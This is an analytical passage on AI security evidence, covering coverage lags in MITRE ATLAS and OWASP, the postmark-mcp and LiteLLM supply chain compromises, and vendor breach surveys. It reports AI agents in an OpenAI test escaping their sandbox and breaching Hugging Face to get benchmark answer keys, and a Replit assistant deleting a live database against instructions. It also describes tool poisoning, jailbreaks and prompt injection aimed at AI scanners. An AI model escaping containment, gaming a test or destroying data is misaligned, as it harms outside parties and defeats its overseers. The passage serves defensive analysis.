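The number of skills doesn't measure how many people lost anything. But the campaign was an attack in the wild, so it is better evidence of what criminals do to OpenClaw's users than any of MITRE's four case studies. MITRE's investigation covered only work by researchers, although the campaign was already under way. It may not have had time to confirm the details.

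MITRE used the four OpenClaw case studies to judge which attacks are likely. It counted how often each technique appeared and suggested that defenders concentrate on the most frequent. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, wrote that the team had found the techniques "that adversaries rely on". But all four cases were demonstrations by researchers and involved no adversaries, so the count only shows which techniques researchers used.

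### The seven new techniques

MITRE says it discovered "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw", then says in the next sentence that all the techniques had been "either demonstrated or realized elsewhere in the wild". A technique that has worked elsewhere isn't unique to OpenClaw, so the two statements can't both be literally true. MITRE probably meant that the seven were new to its catalogue.

The investigation doesn't identify the seven new techniques. Its table has 14 techniques, but at least eight were in ATLAS before January 2026, including memory poisoning and the theft of credentials from an agent's configuration. That leaves at most six that could be new, so at least one of the seven isn't in the table.

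MITRE's July 2026 data file offers some candidates. It dates four techniques to 30 January:

- Escape to Host, which means getting out of a sandbox and into the computer that runs it.
- Exploitation for Credential Access, the use of a software flaw to steal credentials.
- Exploitation for Defense Evasion, the use of a software flaw to get around security features.
- AI Agent, the use of a victim's own agent to receive and carry out an attacker's commands.

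Each fits part of a case study, but three of the four have counterparts in ATT&CK. The exception is the use of an agent as a command channel. If these are among MITRE's seven, much of the novelty is in applying familiar hacking methods to a new product. These attacks are still worth recording, because an OpenClaw user may not realise that a web link can switch off the agent's safeguards.

The phrase "in the wild" has already misled readers. MITRE's "demonstrated" label doesn't require a real adversary, and the investigation's table lists only supply chain compromise and exfiltration through an agent's tools as "realized". But Adversa AI, which sells AI security, quotes MITRE's sentence and concludes that "These attacks are happening now". Its examples are the exposed panels and the 4,000 downloads, which both come from researchers' work.

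### The postmark-mcp package

The malicious package postmark-mcp is a much better example of a hostile attack on agents' tools. The steps come from PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, with the number of clean versions from Help Net Security:

1. An attacker registers the name postmark-mcp on npm, posing as Postmark, a company that delivers email for businesses.
2. The attacker publishes fifteen clean versions of an MCP server that lets agents send email through Postmark.
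3. The package passes 1,000 downloads a week.
4. The attacker publishes an update with one extra line of code, which adds the attacker's address as a blind copy on every email.
5. Users who install the update and keep using the tool send the attacker a copy of everything.

Security specialists call this a rug pull. A company that inspected the package before adopting it would have found nothing wrong, because the attacker added the harmful line later. MITRE also warns that installed copies can remain harmful after the registry removes the package.

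MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* says, citing Koi, that adversaries took private data through a poisoned MCP server. This makes postmark-mcp a compromise, not just an attempt. The size of the loss is unclear because weekly download counts can include automated downloads, and they don't show how many people installed the bad version or what their emails contained.

The agent called the tool correctly, and the tool sent the email plus one extra copy. The attack didn't work through the model, so the same line of code in an ordinary email library would have done the same damage. The case supports a category for malicious agent tools, but it isn't evidence that criminals have manipulated a model through a tool's description.

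### How long the frameworks took

The table compares six attacks. OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, so all its lags are measured to that month. A negative lag means a framework already had a suitable entry when the attack became public. An asterisk marks an entry that preceded any known malicious use.

| Attack | First public demonstration | First known malicious use | ATLAS entry | ATLAS lag (months) | Closest OWASP category | OWASP lag (months) |
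| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's description | April 2025 | None confirmed | March 2026; own sub-entry July 2026 | 11–12*; 15–16* | Supply chain (broad) | About 8* |
| Harmful code in an agent's tool | None earlier than the malicious use | September 2025 | March 2026; own sub-entry July 2026 | 6–7; 10–11 | Supply chain (broad) | About 3 |
| Memory poisoning | 2024 | February 2026, reportedly | September 2025 | 9–21* | Memory and context poisoning | 11–23* |
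| Malicious skills | 26 January 2026 | By 1 February 2026 | February 2026 | About 1 or less | Supply chain (broad) | About −1.5* |
| Exposed agent control panels | 25 January 2026 | None confirmed | No own entry; related ones September 2025 | About −4* | Identity and privilege abuse (broad) | About −1.5* |
| Agent used as a command channel | 3 February 2026 | None confirmed | 30 January 2026 | About 0* | Goal hijack (broad) | About −2* |

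Most of the ATLAS dates are creation dates from the July 2026 data. Some of the other dates are approximate. PromptRiskDB gives 1 April 2025 for a demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs hid instructions in an MCP tool's description, and 1 September for postmark-mcp, but both are probably placeholders for the month. *Trust No AI* describes memory poisoning attacks on ChatGPT from 2024. AICSR says that Microsoft confirmed memory poisoning in the wild in February 2026, but MITRE still labelled it "demonstrated" in July, so the claim of malicious use needs stronger evidence.

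An earlier demonstration of any of these attacks would lengthen its lag. OWASP's lags would be shorter if we counted the guides it published before its Top 10, which discussed some of these threats.

The command-channel entry's creation date is four days before HiddenLayer published the demonstration that MITRE cites for it. Whoever wrote the entry may have seen HiddenLayer's work before publication or had an older example in mind. Users probably couldn't see the entry until it was released in February.

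The lag varies too much to give a typical figure. ATLAS took most of a year or longer to list attacks through tool descriptions and memory, but only a few weeks to list malicious skills. For five of the six attacks in the table, at least one framework had a suitable entry before any known malicious use. This is partly because the frameworks accept demonstrations as evidence, and partly because three of the four OWASP categories in the table are broad and together cover five of the six attacks.

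### What sets the lag

Release schedules explain some of the delay. MITRE's list of updates shows no releases between March and October 2024, or between October 2024 and March 2025. If new attacks appear evenly over a seven-month gap, the average wait for the next release is three and a half months. With the monthly releases that Cunningham and Dotter describe, it falls to about two weeks.

But the schedule can't explain why tool poisoning took so long to be listed. Invariant Labs published its demonstration in April 2025, and MITRE updated ATLAS in August, September and October of that year without adding an entry for it. The delay must have had another cause, such as a lack of staff time or of anyone to propose the entry.

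Outside contributors seem to have a large effect on how soon the frameworks list new attacks. Zenity says that it and MITRE adapted 14 of the agent techniques added to ATLAS in 2025 from Zenity's AI Agents Attack Matrix. Importing an existing list is much quicker than writing new entries, which helps explain why ATLAS acquired so many agent techniques at once.

Zenity also wrote up SesameOp, a backdoor that hid its commands in traffic to OpenAI's service. Microsoft described it on 3 November 2025, and MITRE's entry dates from 24 December, 51 days later. Zenity was ready to turn SesameOp into a case study and a technique, but there may be no company ready to do that for a less interesting or less marketable attack.

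Contributors can also get a technique listed before there is much evidence for it. In AI Agent Clickbait, which Zenity contributed, a web page lures an agent into clicking or copying something. Zenity calls this "a new class of attack" and illustrates it with a hypothetical example. Zenity also contributed AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious data where an agent's tools will retrieve it. MITRE still labelled that technique "feasible" eight months after creating its entry.

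OWASP updates its lists through rounds of drafting, review and voting. If it revises the agentic list once a year, an attack that appears just after publication goes unlisted for about twelve months, and the average delay is six months. The list is also limited to ten categories, so OWASP must remove or merge one to give a new attack its own, whereas MITRE can simply add an entry. Most new attacks therefore go under an existing OWASP heading.

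### Whether broad categories keep pace

A broad category can be enough for a defender. ATLAS had an entry for AI supply chain compromise long before postmark-mcp. A company that followed it by reviewing each update to its agents' tools could have caught the extra line without having heard of a rug pull. Similarly, the advice to keep administrative panels off the public internet long predates OpenClaw and would have protected its users.

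Frameworks also can't give every demonstration its own entry. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four pieces of research on attacking agents that appeared in about ten days in July. At that rate, MITRE would have to add about a dozen techniques a month to give each one an entry. Some of the research involved familiar mistakes. Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, for example, didn't check whether a click came from the user, so another extension could forge a click and make Claude read the user's email.

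The trouble starts when a broad category combines attacks that need different defences. When MITRE added AI Agent Tool Poisoning in March 2026, the entry covered both hidden instructions and hidden code, with the single label "realized". In July it split the entry into three:

| Sub-technique | How the tool does harm | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition and Instructions | Its description contains instructions for the model | Demonstrated |
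| Implementation | Its code does something the user didn't ask for | Realized |
| Runtime Response | Its answers contain instructions for the model | Feasible |

For four months, therefore, readers of the broad entry could have concluded that criminals had used tool poisoning in general, when MITRE's evidence concerned harmful code. A company that relied on the entry could have bought protection against hidden instructions because of an attack that didn't use them. A company could also make the reverse mistake and rely on a scanner for malicious code, which may find nothing in a tool whose only harmful part is its description.

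The "demonstrated" label may be too low for hidden instructions. MITRE's definition includes the instruction files of agent skills, and Snyk had confirmed malicious instructions in 76 skills on one marketplace.

Splitting and merging entries also makes lags hard to measure. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* lists a separate technique, AML.T0104, which AICSR says entered ATLAS in February 2026. The July data has no entry with that number. MITRE moved most of the text into a sub-technique of a broader entry and gave the sub-technique a creation date of 31 July. Anyone using only the July data would calculate a six-month lag for malicious skills, although ATLAS had listed the method within about one month.

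Links between frameworks are even weaker evidence. AICSR reports that the mapping from ATLAS to OWASP's agentic list now covers all ten categories. This helps companies that use both, but two frameworks can include the same category even if no attacker has ever used it.

### The evidence in OWASP's 2026 report

OWASP publishes a separate report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, that reviews the evidence for its agentic categories. According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition links nearly every category to CVEs, vendor advisories or breach reports. This is an improvement because readers can now look up each example, though a CVE doesn't show that an attack took place.

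Help Net Security describes six of the examples in enough detail to check what each involved:

| Example | What happened | Real adversary? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| postmark-mcp | An attacker copied users' emails | Yes |
| LiteLLM compromise, March 2026 | An attacker published two versions with a backdoor | Yes |
| CVE-2025-6514, in MCP software | A flaw let outsiders run code | None reported |
| CVE-2026-22708, in the coding tool Cursor | A flaw let attackers hide commands behind ones the user had already approved | None reported |
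| CVE-2025-59532, in OpenAI's Codex CLI | The agent's own output could change the limits of its sandbox | None reported |
| Replit database deletion, 2025 | A coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions | No attacker |

Two of the six examples involved a real adversary. None of the three CVEs is among the eleven AI-related entries described earlier from CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, though attackers may have used them without CISA finding out. Help Net Security probably chose these examples because they were striking, so the share involving a real adversary may be different across the whole report.

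The Replit case shows that an agent with too much access can do serious damage by itself. OWASP reasonably argues that an attacker could use the same permissions through prompt injection. The case is therefore evidence of what an attack could do, but it should not count as an attack.

In both hostile cases, the attackers tampered with software that agents or their developers trusted. The extra line in postmark-mcp needed no prompt injection, and the attacker who compromised LiteLLM got in with a stolen publishing token. According to Help Net Security, OWASP treats prompt injection as the common factor in most of the incidents, which may be true of the report as a whole. For now, though, these two cases support OWASP's supply chain category much better than they support its emphasis on prompt injection.

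## Attacks using AI and attacks on AI

The LiteLLM compromise is hard to classify because the attacker tampered with software that companies use to run language models and, by one account, was itself an AI bot. Threat reports often group events like this with phishing emails that criminals wrote with a chatbot, under the heading "AI threats". In most of the cases these reports describe, AI was only the attacker's tool, so those cases are weak evidence for a taxonomy of attacks on AI.

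### How reports mix the two

Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025), a version of its annual security report for policymakers, puts attackers who automate their intrusions with AI under the same heading as attackers who use prompt injection and data poisoning against AI systems. Anthropic did something similar in a September 2026 report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, that report covers cyberattacks, state surveillance, weapons software and the copying of Anthropic's own models.

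Sources can also classify the same event differently, as an attack using AI or an attack on AI. In August 2025, malware called s1ngularity spread through infected software packages. It looked for AI coding tools on the victim's computer, ran them with loosened permissions to search for passwords and keys, and stole about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) lists it under "Malware with a model inside". Microsoft (2026), in a staff member's summary of the same annual report, lists it as an example of AI as an attack surface.

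### Two questions to ask of each event

Two questions separate most of these cases:

1. Was an AI system the target? The answer is yes if the attacker tried to alter, disable, copy, take over or get unauthorised use of an AI system, including the software and credentials it depends on.
2. Did the attack exploit a property of the model? One way to check is to imagine an ordinary program in the model's place. If the attack would still work, the answer is no.

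| Event | AI system the target? | Property of the model exploited? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A criminal has a chatbot write phishing emails | No | No |
| A thief steals a key and resells access to a model | Yes | No |
| s1ngularity takes over coding tools to find secrets | Yes, as a means to an end | No |
| A user talks a chatbot out of its safeguards to get malware | Yes | Yes |
| Twitter users corrupt Tay through the messages it learns from | Yes | Yes |

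An event supports a category of model-level attack, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, only if both answers are yes. If the first answer is yes and the second is no, the event can support a category for supply chain attacks or stolen credentials. If both answers are no, the event is not evidence of how AI systems fail, even if it is a serious crime.

The s1ngularity case is debatable. The malware did rely on the coding tools to carry out a harmful request, but it was already running on the victim's computer and could have searched the files with an ordinary script.

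### Anthropic's map of misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out banned accounts with too little detail to analyse. Anthropic summarised what each account had done, extracted the hacking techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques. Verizon included some of the results, based on 11 months of data, in its 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report.

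Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Malware development was the most common purpose, with 560 accounts (67%), and 65% of accounts involved requests for help disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also say that a growing number of attackers use AI, but a change in the mix of selected accounts can't show that. They found that lateral movement distinguishes the most dangerous users, but this may partly result from their scoring, which they say gives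 such techniques the most weight.

These findings are useful for understanding criminals and spies, but the intended victims were mostly other people's computers and networks, and Claude was the tool. When an attacker has Claude write malware to steal files from Windows computers, we learn nothing about whether Claude is vulnerable to data poisoning. Most of the 13,873 observations therefore get two "no" answers.

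The exception is users who got past Claude's safeguards, since that counts as a jailbreak and gets two yeses. Guru and colleagues don't say how many of the 832 did this, and the number of bans is a poor substitute because a user can break the rules without tricking the model, by asking for something that looks innocent. For example, the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes malware called HONESTCUE that prompts Gemini to write a short program that downloads and runs a file. Google considers the request harmless on its face, since plenty of legitimate software does the same. ATLAS has a technique for jailbreaks, so Anthropic could make its data much more relevant to AI taxonomies by also mapping the same accounts to ATLAS.

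The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The group connected Claude Code to hacking tools through MCP servers, and the agent then carried out much of the attack itself. The attackers set up these servers for their own use and nobody attacked the servers, although someone searching for evidence of MCP threats could easily count this case.

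### Who compromised LiteLLM

LiteLLM is harder to classify, partly because published accounts differ on who attacked it. Help Net Security, reporting on OWASP's review of agent security, attributes the whole operation to a bot called hackerbot-claw and says the bot needed no human direction after launch. According to this account, anyone who installed the bad update also installed the bot.

Three reports from companies that investigated the attack instead attribute the two malicious versions to TeamPCP, a criminal group: Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), and Korolevski and Polkovnychenko's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (2026). The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that TeamPCP claimed responsibility,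 and Google's incident response team, Mandiant, worked with affected organisations.

The bot did have a part in the story, but an earlier one. Together with Snyk's account, Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* gives this sequence:

1. In late February 2026, hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured workflow in the repository of Trivy, the security scanner, and stole an access token.
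2. On 19 March, TeamPCP used access left over from that breach to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials.
3. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without fixing which version to use, and lost the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.
4. On 24 March, TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed up for about three hours.

The bot's theft a month earlier helped TeamPCP compromise LiteLLM, but it's less clear whether TeamPCP also ran the bot. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site, treats the bot's operators and TeamPCP as the same people, while Integrity360 lists them separately. The CyberSec Guru also reports that the bot described itself as powered by Claude Opus 4.5, but the only source for this is the bot itself.

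VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* reports that the malicious versions of LiteLLM contained a program for stealing credentials, and that LiteLLM's maker confirmed the compromise and traced it to Trivy. TeamPCP then made money from stolen credentials through ransomware and extortion gangs. These details don't fit a fully automated attack.

The answer to the first question is yes, because TeamPCP altered LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models. The answer to the second is no, because Korolevski and Polkovnychenko trace the original breach to an automated GitHub workflow that the attacker abused, and the malicious code would have worked just as well in a package for sending text messages. Three days later, TeamPCP compromised such a package from the communications company Telnyx. The attackers may have chosen LiteLLM mainly because so many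 companies install it.

If the bot was an AI, as claimed, the February theft was an attack using AI, but its target was a security scanner. The whole chain is good evidence for a supply chain category but doesn't support any category of model-level attack, even though the bot and an AI company were involved.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Help Net Security reports that the agents were trying to get the answer keys to a benchmark.

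AI was clearly the means of attack, but it's less obvious that an AI system was the target. Although Hugging Face is an AI company, answer keys are information about a test, and an intruder could take them without touching a model. If the agents wanted only the answer keys, an AI system probably wasn't the target, since they had no need to fool or alter a model at Hugging Face.

The breach also doesn't fit the usual meaning of "in the wild". The victim was a real company with a system in use, but no criminal or government had ordered the attack. Counting it as hostile use of AI would treat a containment failure as evidence of what adversaries do. It fits more naturally with the Replit case, in which an agent deleted a database with no attacker involved, although this breach harmed an outside company. Taxonomies can reasonably cite it under categories for agents that exceed their permissions.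 MITRE's "realized" label requires a threat actor, so MITRE would have to decide whether an agent that nobody told to attack can be one.

### A count of two threat reports

Google's February and May 2026 reports describe their cases in enough detail to sort. The count below follows these rules:

- A case is one attacker, malware family, service or campaign that did something specific. An attacker that appears twice in a report counts once.
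- General remarks about what attackers do, appendix tables, and cases recalled from earlier reports don't count.
- An attempt counts even if it failed.
- Opening or pooling accounts to get around a provider's limits counts as an attack on AI, because the provider loses money or control over its service.

| How AI was involved | February | May | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only as a tool | 8 | 9 | Researching phishing targets; writing malware |
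| As a tool, after an attempt to get past the model's safeguards | 3 | 2 | Spies posing as security experts to get Gemini's help |
| As a target, without exploiting the model | 1 | 4 | Stolen API keys; LiteLLM; malicious OpenClaw skills; account abuse |
| As a target, by exploiting the model | 1 | 0 | An attempt to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning |
| Total | 13 | 15 | |

Of the 28 cases, 17 (61%) were purely attacks using AI. The other 11 were attacks on AI in the broad sense, but five of these were jailbreaks by people who wanted the model's help with something else. Excluding the jailbreaks leaves six cases (21%). Based on Google's descriptions, none of the 28 was an indirect prompt injection, a data poisoning attack or an attempt to make a detector misclassify an input.

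Google's May report separates "AI as a Tool" from "AI as a Target", which many reports don't do. But the two cases in its section on AI as a target, LiteLLM and the OpenClaw skills, didn't exploit a model, as Google describes them. The two cases that tried to are in the section on AI as a tool. The headings don't show whether an attack was aimed at a model, so a reader looking for model-level attacks would search the wrong section.

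Another reader might split some cases differently. TeamPCP compromised several projects, but counting each one separately would raise the number of attacks on AI software only slightly, because most of them weren't AI projects. A bigger problem is that Google can see what people type into Gemini, so its reports probably contain far more misuse of Gemini than attacks on other companies' AI systems. The count covers only two reports and can't be used to estimate how common either kind of attack is.

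Google's later reports would probably give a different mix of attacks using AI and attacks on AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* says the September edition describes extortion gangs that stole companies' AI models, prompts and research. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* reports from the same edition that TeamPCP's newer malware contained text meant to trigger the safety features of AI security scanners, so that they would stop analysing the code. This is an indirect prompt injection by real criminals, though nobody has shown that it worked.

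The November edition describes a North Korean group that changed the settings of victims' copies of Claude Code so that starting the program downloaded a backdoor, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. The attack targeted an AI tool, but changing an ordinary program's settings file could have the same effect.

Microsoft's data on attacks against AI systems running on Azure is closer to what a taxonomy needs. Malicious link injection made up 52% of the observed attack activity, jailbreaks 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. At least the jailbreaks are model-level attacks. But Microsoft's summary gives shares without totals, and doesn't show how many attempts succeeded or whether a few persistent testers produced most of them.

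### How the mixture inflates the evidence

Suppose a security company records 10 attacks on AI systems and 40 attacks using AI in one year, then 10 and 90 the next. It can truthfully report that "AI attacks" have doubled. A customer who responds by buying a prompt injection filter for its chatbot has misread the figures, because attacks on AI systems haven't increased.

Similar confusion can arise within a framework. Google's May report ends with a table of twelve ATLAS techniques that attackers used "to target AI systems or conduct malicious activity", a broad description that includes attacks on other targets. PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, appears as an example for five of the twelve. It sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and follows Gemini's instructions on where to tap. The malware did try to get round Gemini's safeguards, but its victims were phone owners, and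 the five techniques include deploying an agent and generating commands. A reader who knows ATLAS as a catalogue of attacks on AI could take this as evidence that attackers have used five more methods against AI systems. The deepfake stories among OWASP's incident records caused similar confusion.

I think it is reasonable for the frameworks to cover both attacks using AI and attacks on AI. A bank's security team has to deal with deepfaked phone calls as well as attacks on the bank's chatbot, and may not want two catalogues. Some incidents also involve both, such as jailbreaking a model to obtain ransomware, and a catalogue that left out either half would describe the crime badly.

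MITRE could supply the missing labels by adding two fields to each ATLAS technique and case study, one for each question, with "unclear" as an allowed answer for cases like s1ngularity. A "realized" label on Generate Deepfakes would then mean that criminals make deepfakes, and readers would not mistake it for a finding about the security of AI systems. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to expand ATT&CK to cover how attackers direct AI agents through a whole operation. ATT&CK seems a better place for this than ATLAS when the target is an ordinary company network.

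## Surveys that claim high rates of AI security breaches

Google's threat reports cover only the attacks that Google saw. A survey asks a known number of companies directly, so it could in principle show what share of them have been attacked. Published figures for attacks on AI range from about 20% to 93%. They differ mainly because the surveys count different events among different groups of companies. None of the figures is a sound estimate of how many companies have suffered an attack on a model.

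### Four surveys and what they leave out

HiddenLayer (2026), the company behind one of the OpenClaw demonstrations, publishes an annual report on threats to AI. IBM (2026) sponsors the Ponemon Institute's yearly study of what data breaches cost. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveys heads of security. *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026) reports a poll by Cognizant, an IT services company.

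| Survey | Who answered | Figure for attacks on AI | Sponsor sells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiddenLayer, March 2026 | 250 IT and security leaders | No overall rate in the announcement; 74% in the previous edition | Security software for AI |
| IBM, July 2026 | 602 organizations that had suffered a data breach | Over 20% had a breach "targeting AI models or applications" | Security software, cloud services and consulting |
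| Gartner, September 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders | 32% had an attack through an AI application's prompt | Research and advice |
| Cognizant, October 2026 | 201 senior security leaders in the US | 83% had an "AI-related security incident" in 24 months | IT services and consulting |

The announcements from HiddenLayer, IBM and Gartner omit the survey questions and the method of recruiting respondents. Recruitment could greatly affect the results, because a manager who has just dealt with an incident may be more willing to answer a survey about AI security, and a vendor's contacts may worry about AI more than people at other companies do.

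The size of HiddenLayer's sample is unclear. The announcement gives it as 250 people, but the web page *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) refers to research from "500+ security professionals". The larger number may include people who contributed in some way other than answering the survey.

### What respondents may count

A head of security who is asked in a survey whether her company had an "AI breach" last year could reasonably answer yes if an employee pasted customer records into a public chatbot, the finance department received a deepfake phone call, a hacker got in through an unpatched copy of Langflow, or a stranger tricked the company's chatbot into revealing its instructions. Only the last of these is a model-level attack.

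Gartner avoids some of this confusion by reporting several kinds of attack separately. Besides the 32% for attacks through a prompt, it gives 29% for attacks on the infrastructure of generative AI applications and 62% for deepfakes. The deepfake figure still combines attacks on AI with attacks that use AI against people, such as a fake call to an employee. According to ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate*, 32% of respondents reported fake audio used against automated voice checks and 30% reported fakes used against face checks, both of which are attacks on AI, like the tax-authority fraud.

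Gartner's figures also combine trivial and serious events. At its London summit, Gartner described its 62% figure for deepfakes as the share with "at least one minor incident". Its analyst Akif Khan told Infosecurity Magazine, for *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses*, that about two-thirds of respondents had seen no attack on their AI applications and about 5% had suffered a major incident. That 5% is about 15 companies. Khan's 5% is the better starting point for estimating a company's chance of serious harm from an attack on its AI applications, though respondents presumably decided for themselves what counted as "major".

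Cognizant's figures are much higher and harder to reconcile with each other. Cognizant reports that 93% of respondents had experienced prompt injection and 92% context poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the information a model works from, but that only 83% had any AI-related incident. If a prompt injection is an AI-related incident, the 83% should be at least 93%. Respondents may have counted blocked attempts as experiencing prompt injection but not as incidents. The 93% may also be a share of only the companies that had an incident, which would be 77% of the whole sample.

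The longer period doesn't explain the gap between Cognizant's and Gartner's figures either. If 32% of companies had a prompt attack each year, and the years were independent, about 54% would have had one within two years. Attacks may have increased since Gartner's survey, and American companies may get more of them, but a difference in what people counted seems at least as likely.

Cognizant also interprets its results inconsistently. Companies where a chief information security officer runs the security program are the most likely to report incidents (93%), which Cognizant attributes mainly to better detection. But the rate is below average among companies that detect incidents within 24 hours (67%) and those that can see all their AI systems (71%), and Cognizant treats these lower rates as a sign that good security works. Either explanation could be right for any of the three groups, and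 the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

Rates also vary with how broadly a survey defines an incident. FusionAuth, which sells login software, found that 65% of its respondents had a confirmed "AI identity-related" incident within a year, according to *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*.

Some surveys count applications rather than companies. Gartner (2026) estimates that 9% of companies' generative AI applications had at least five minor security incidents in 2025. If the applications were independent, a company with ten of them would have a 61% chance of having at least one with that many incidents. The same situation could therefore be correctly reported as 9% per application or 61% per company.

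### IBM's sample of breached companies

IBM sampled only organizations that had suffered a data breach of some kind between March 2025 and February 2026, so its "more than 20%" isn't the share of all companies with a breach of their AI. If one company in ten has a data breach in a year (an invented figure), 20% of those is 2% of all companies. The true share could be higher, because IBM's sample would miss companies where an attack on an AI system didn't lead to a data breach.

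Most of the causes IBM reports are familiar. Compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins accounted for 27% of the AI breaches, and cloud misconfigurations for another 27%. If these are shares of the roughly 120 affected organizations, each represents only about 33 cases. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, gives about one in five for what seem to be the same entry points, perhaps because he used a different breakdown.

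The 92% in that headline means that 92% of companies with an AI incident had inadequate access controls for their AI. This is evidence that weak controls caused the incidents only if companies without an incident had better controls. If 90% of those companies also had inadequate controls, the two groups would hardly differ.

IBM's best-known AI figure this year is that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, mostly for deepfakes and malware. These "AI-enabled" breaches cost $6 million on average. The landing page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* gives the same $6 million as the average cost of an "AI model inversion attack", in which someone reconstructs training data by studying a model's answers. Both averages could round to $6 million, or one description could be a mistake. The difference matters because the landing page's figure, if correct, would be a measured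 loss from an attack on a model itself, which is very rare in the public record. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* gives $6 million as the average for all breaches, but IBM puts that average at $4.99 million.

### How a few wrong answers create most of the breaches

Even a clear question gets some wrong answers, and they do the most damage when the event is rare. Suppose that attackers really hit the AI systems of 2% of companies, all of which know it and say so. Suppose also that 10% of the other companies wrongly say yes, perhaps because they are thinking of a deepfake call. The survey then reports:

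0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 10% = 2% + 9.8% = 11.8%

The reported rate is almost six times the true one, and 83% of the companies that reported an attack never had one. Attacked companies that wrongly answer no can't balance this error. If half of the attacked companies don't know about the attack, the reported rate falls only to 10.8%.

In principle, a researcher could correct the result. If all attacked companies say yes and a share f of the others wrongly does too, then:

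true rate = (reported rate − f) / (1 − f)

The trouble is that the answer depends heavily on f, which nobody has measured for these surveys:

| Wrong yes answers among companies not attacked | True rate behind a reported 11.8% |
| --- | --- |
| 8% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 11% | 0.9% |
| 11.8% | 0% |

Asking more companies doesn't help, because a larger sample measures the 11.8% more precisely without showing how much of it is error.

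Wrong answers can also create or hide a trend. If the share of companies attacked doubles to 4%, the reported rate rises only from 11.8% to 13.6%. If that share stays at 2% but news coverage leads twice as many unaffected companies to say yes, the reported rate rises to 21.6%.

Careless answers can't explain the highest figures, though. For HiddenLayer to get 74% when the true rate was 2%, more than 73% of the unaffected companies would have had to say yes by mistake. It's more likely that respondents understood "AI breach" very broadly, that the sample was unusual, or that many more companies had some kind of breach. Answers in HiddenLayer's previous edition suggest a broad meaning, since 45% of respondents reported tracing breaches to malware in models from public repositories, and 33% to chatbots. Such malware can take over a computer without affecting how any model behaves.

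Incident databases can also record survey answers as incidents. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, records a survey by the security vendor Bitdefender. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, treats the 59.2% of respondents who reported AI-driven social engineering as evidence of "realized harm". Anyone who uses the monitor to check a vendor's survey could therefore be comparing it with another survey.

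### What practitioners told academic researchers

Kathrin Grosse and her colleagues, who have no security product to sell, have asked similar questions. Their work predates most of today's AI agents, so it is better evidence of how people answer such questions than of current attack rates.

*Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2022 interview study of 15 practitioners by a team including Grosse and Lukas Bieringer, found that practitioners often confused machine learning security with threats that have no direct connection to machine learning. This confusion can produce false positives in a survey. If a respondent describes a stolen password as an "attack on our model", a yes-or-no question will count it, but an interviewer can ask what happened and notice the mistake.

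The group's later questionnaire study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had encountered and those that worried them. The sample is smaller than most of the vendors' samples, but the researchers published their methods and examined responses about particular attacks, which makes the results easier to interpret than a single breach rate.

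*When Your AI Becomes a Target*, published by Grosse and colleagues in 2024, combines incidents they collected themselves with earlier public reports in a database of 32 incidents. Many came from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy, although the database also includes direct attacks on AI. Companies seldom disclose such incidents, so the low total doesn't prove that attacks were rare. By contrast, in HiddenLayer's first survey, from the same year, 77% of 150 respondents, or about 115 companies, said they had identified breaches of their AI. The difference is probably due largely to how much detail each method required before counting an incident.

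### Changes from year to year

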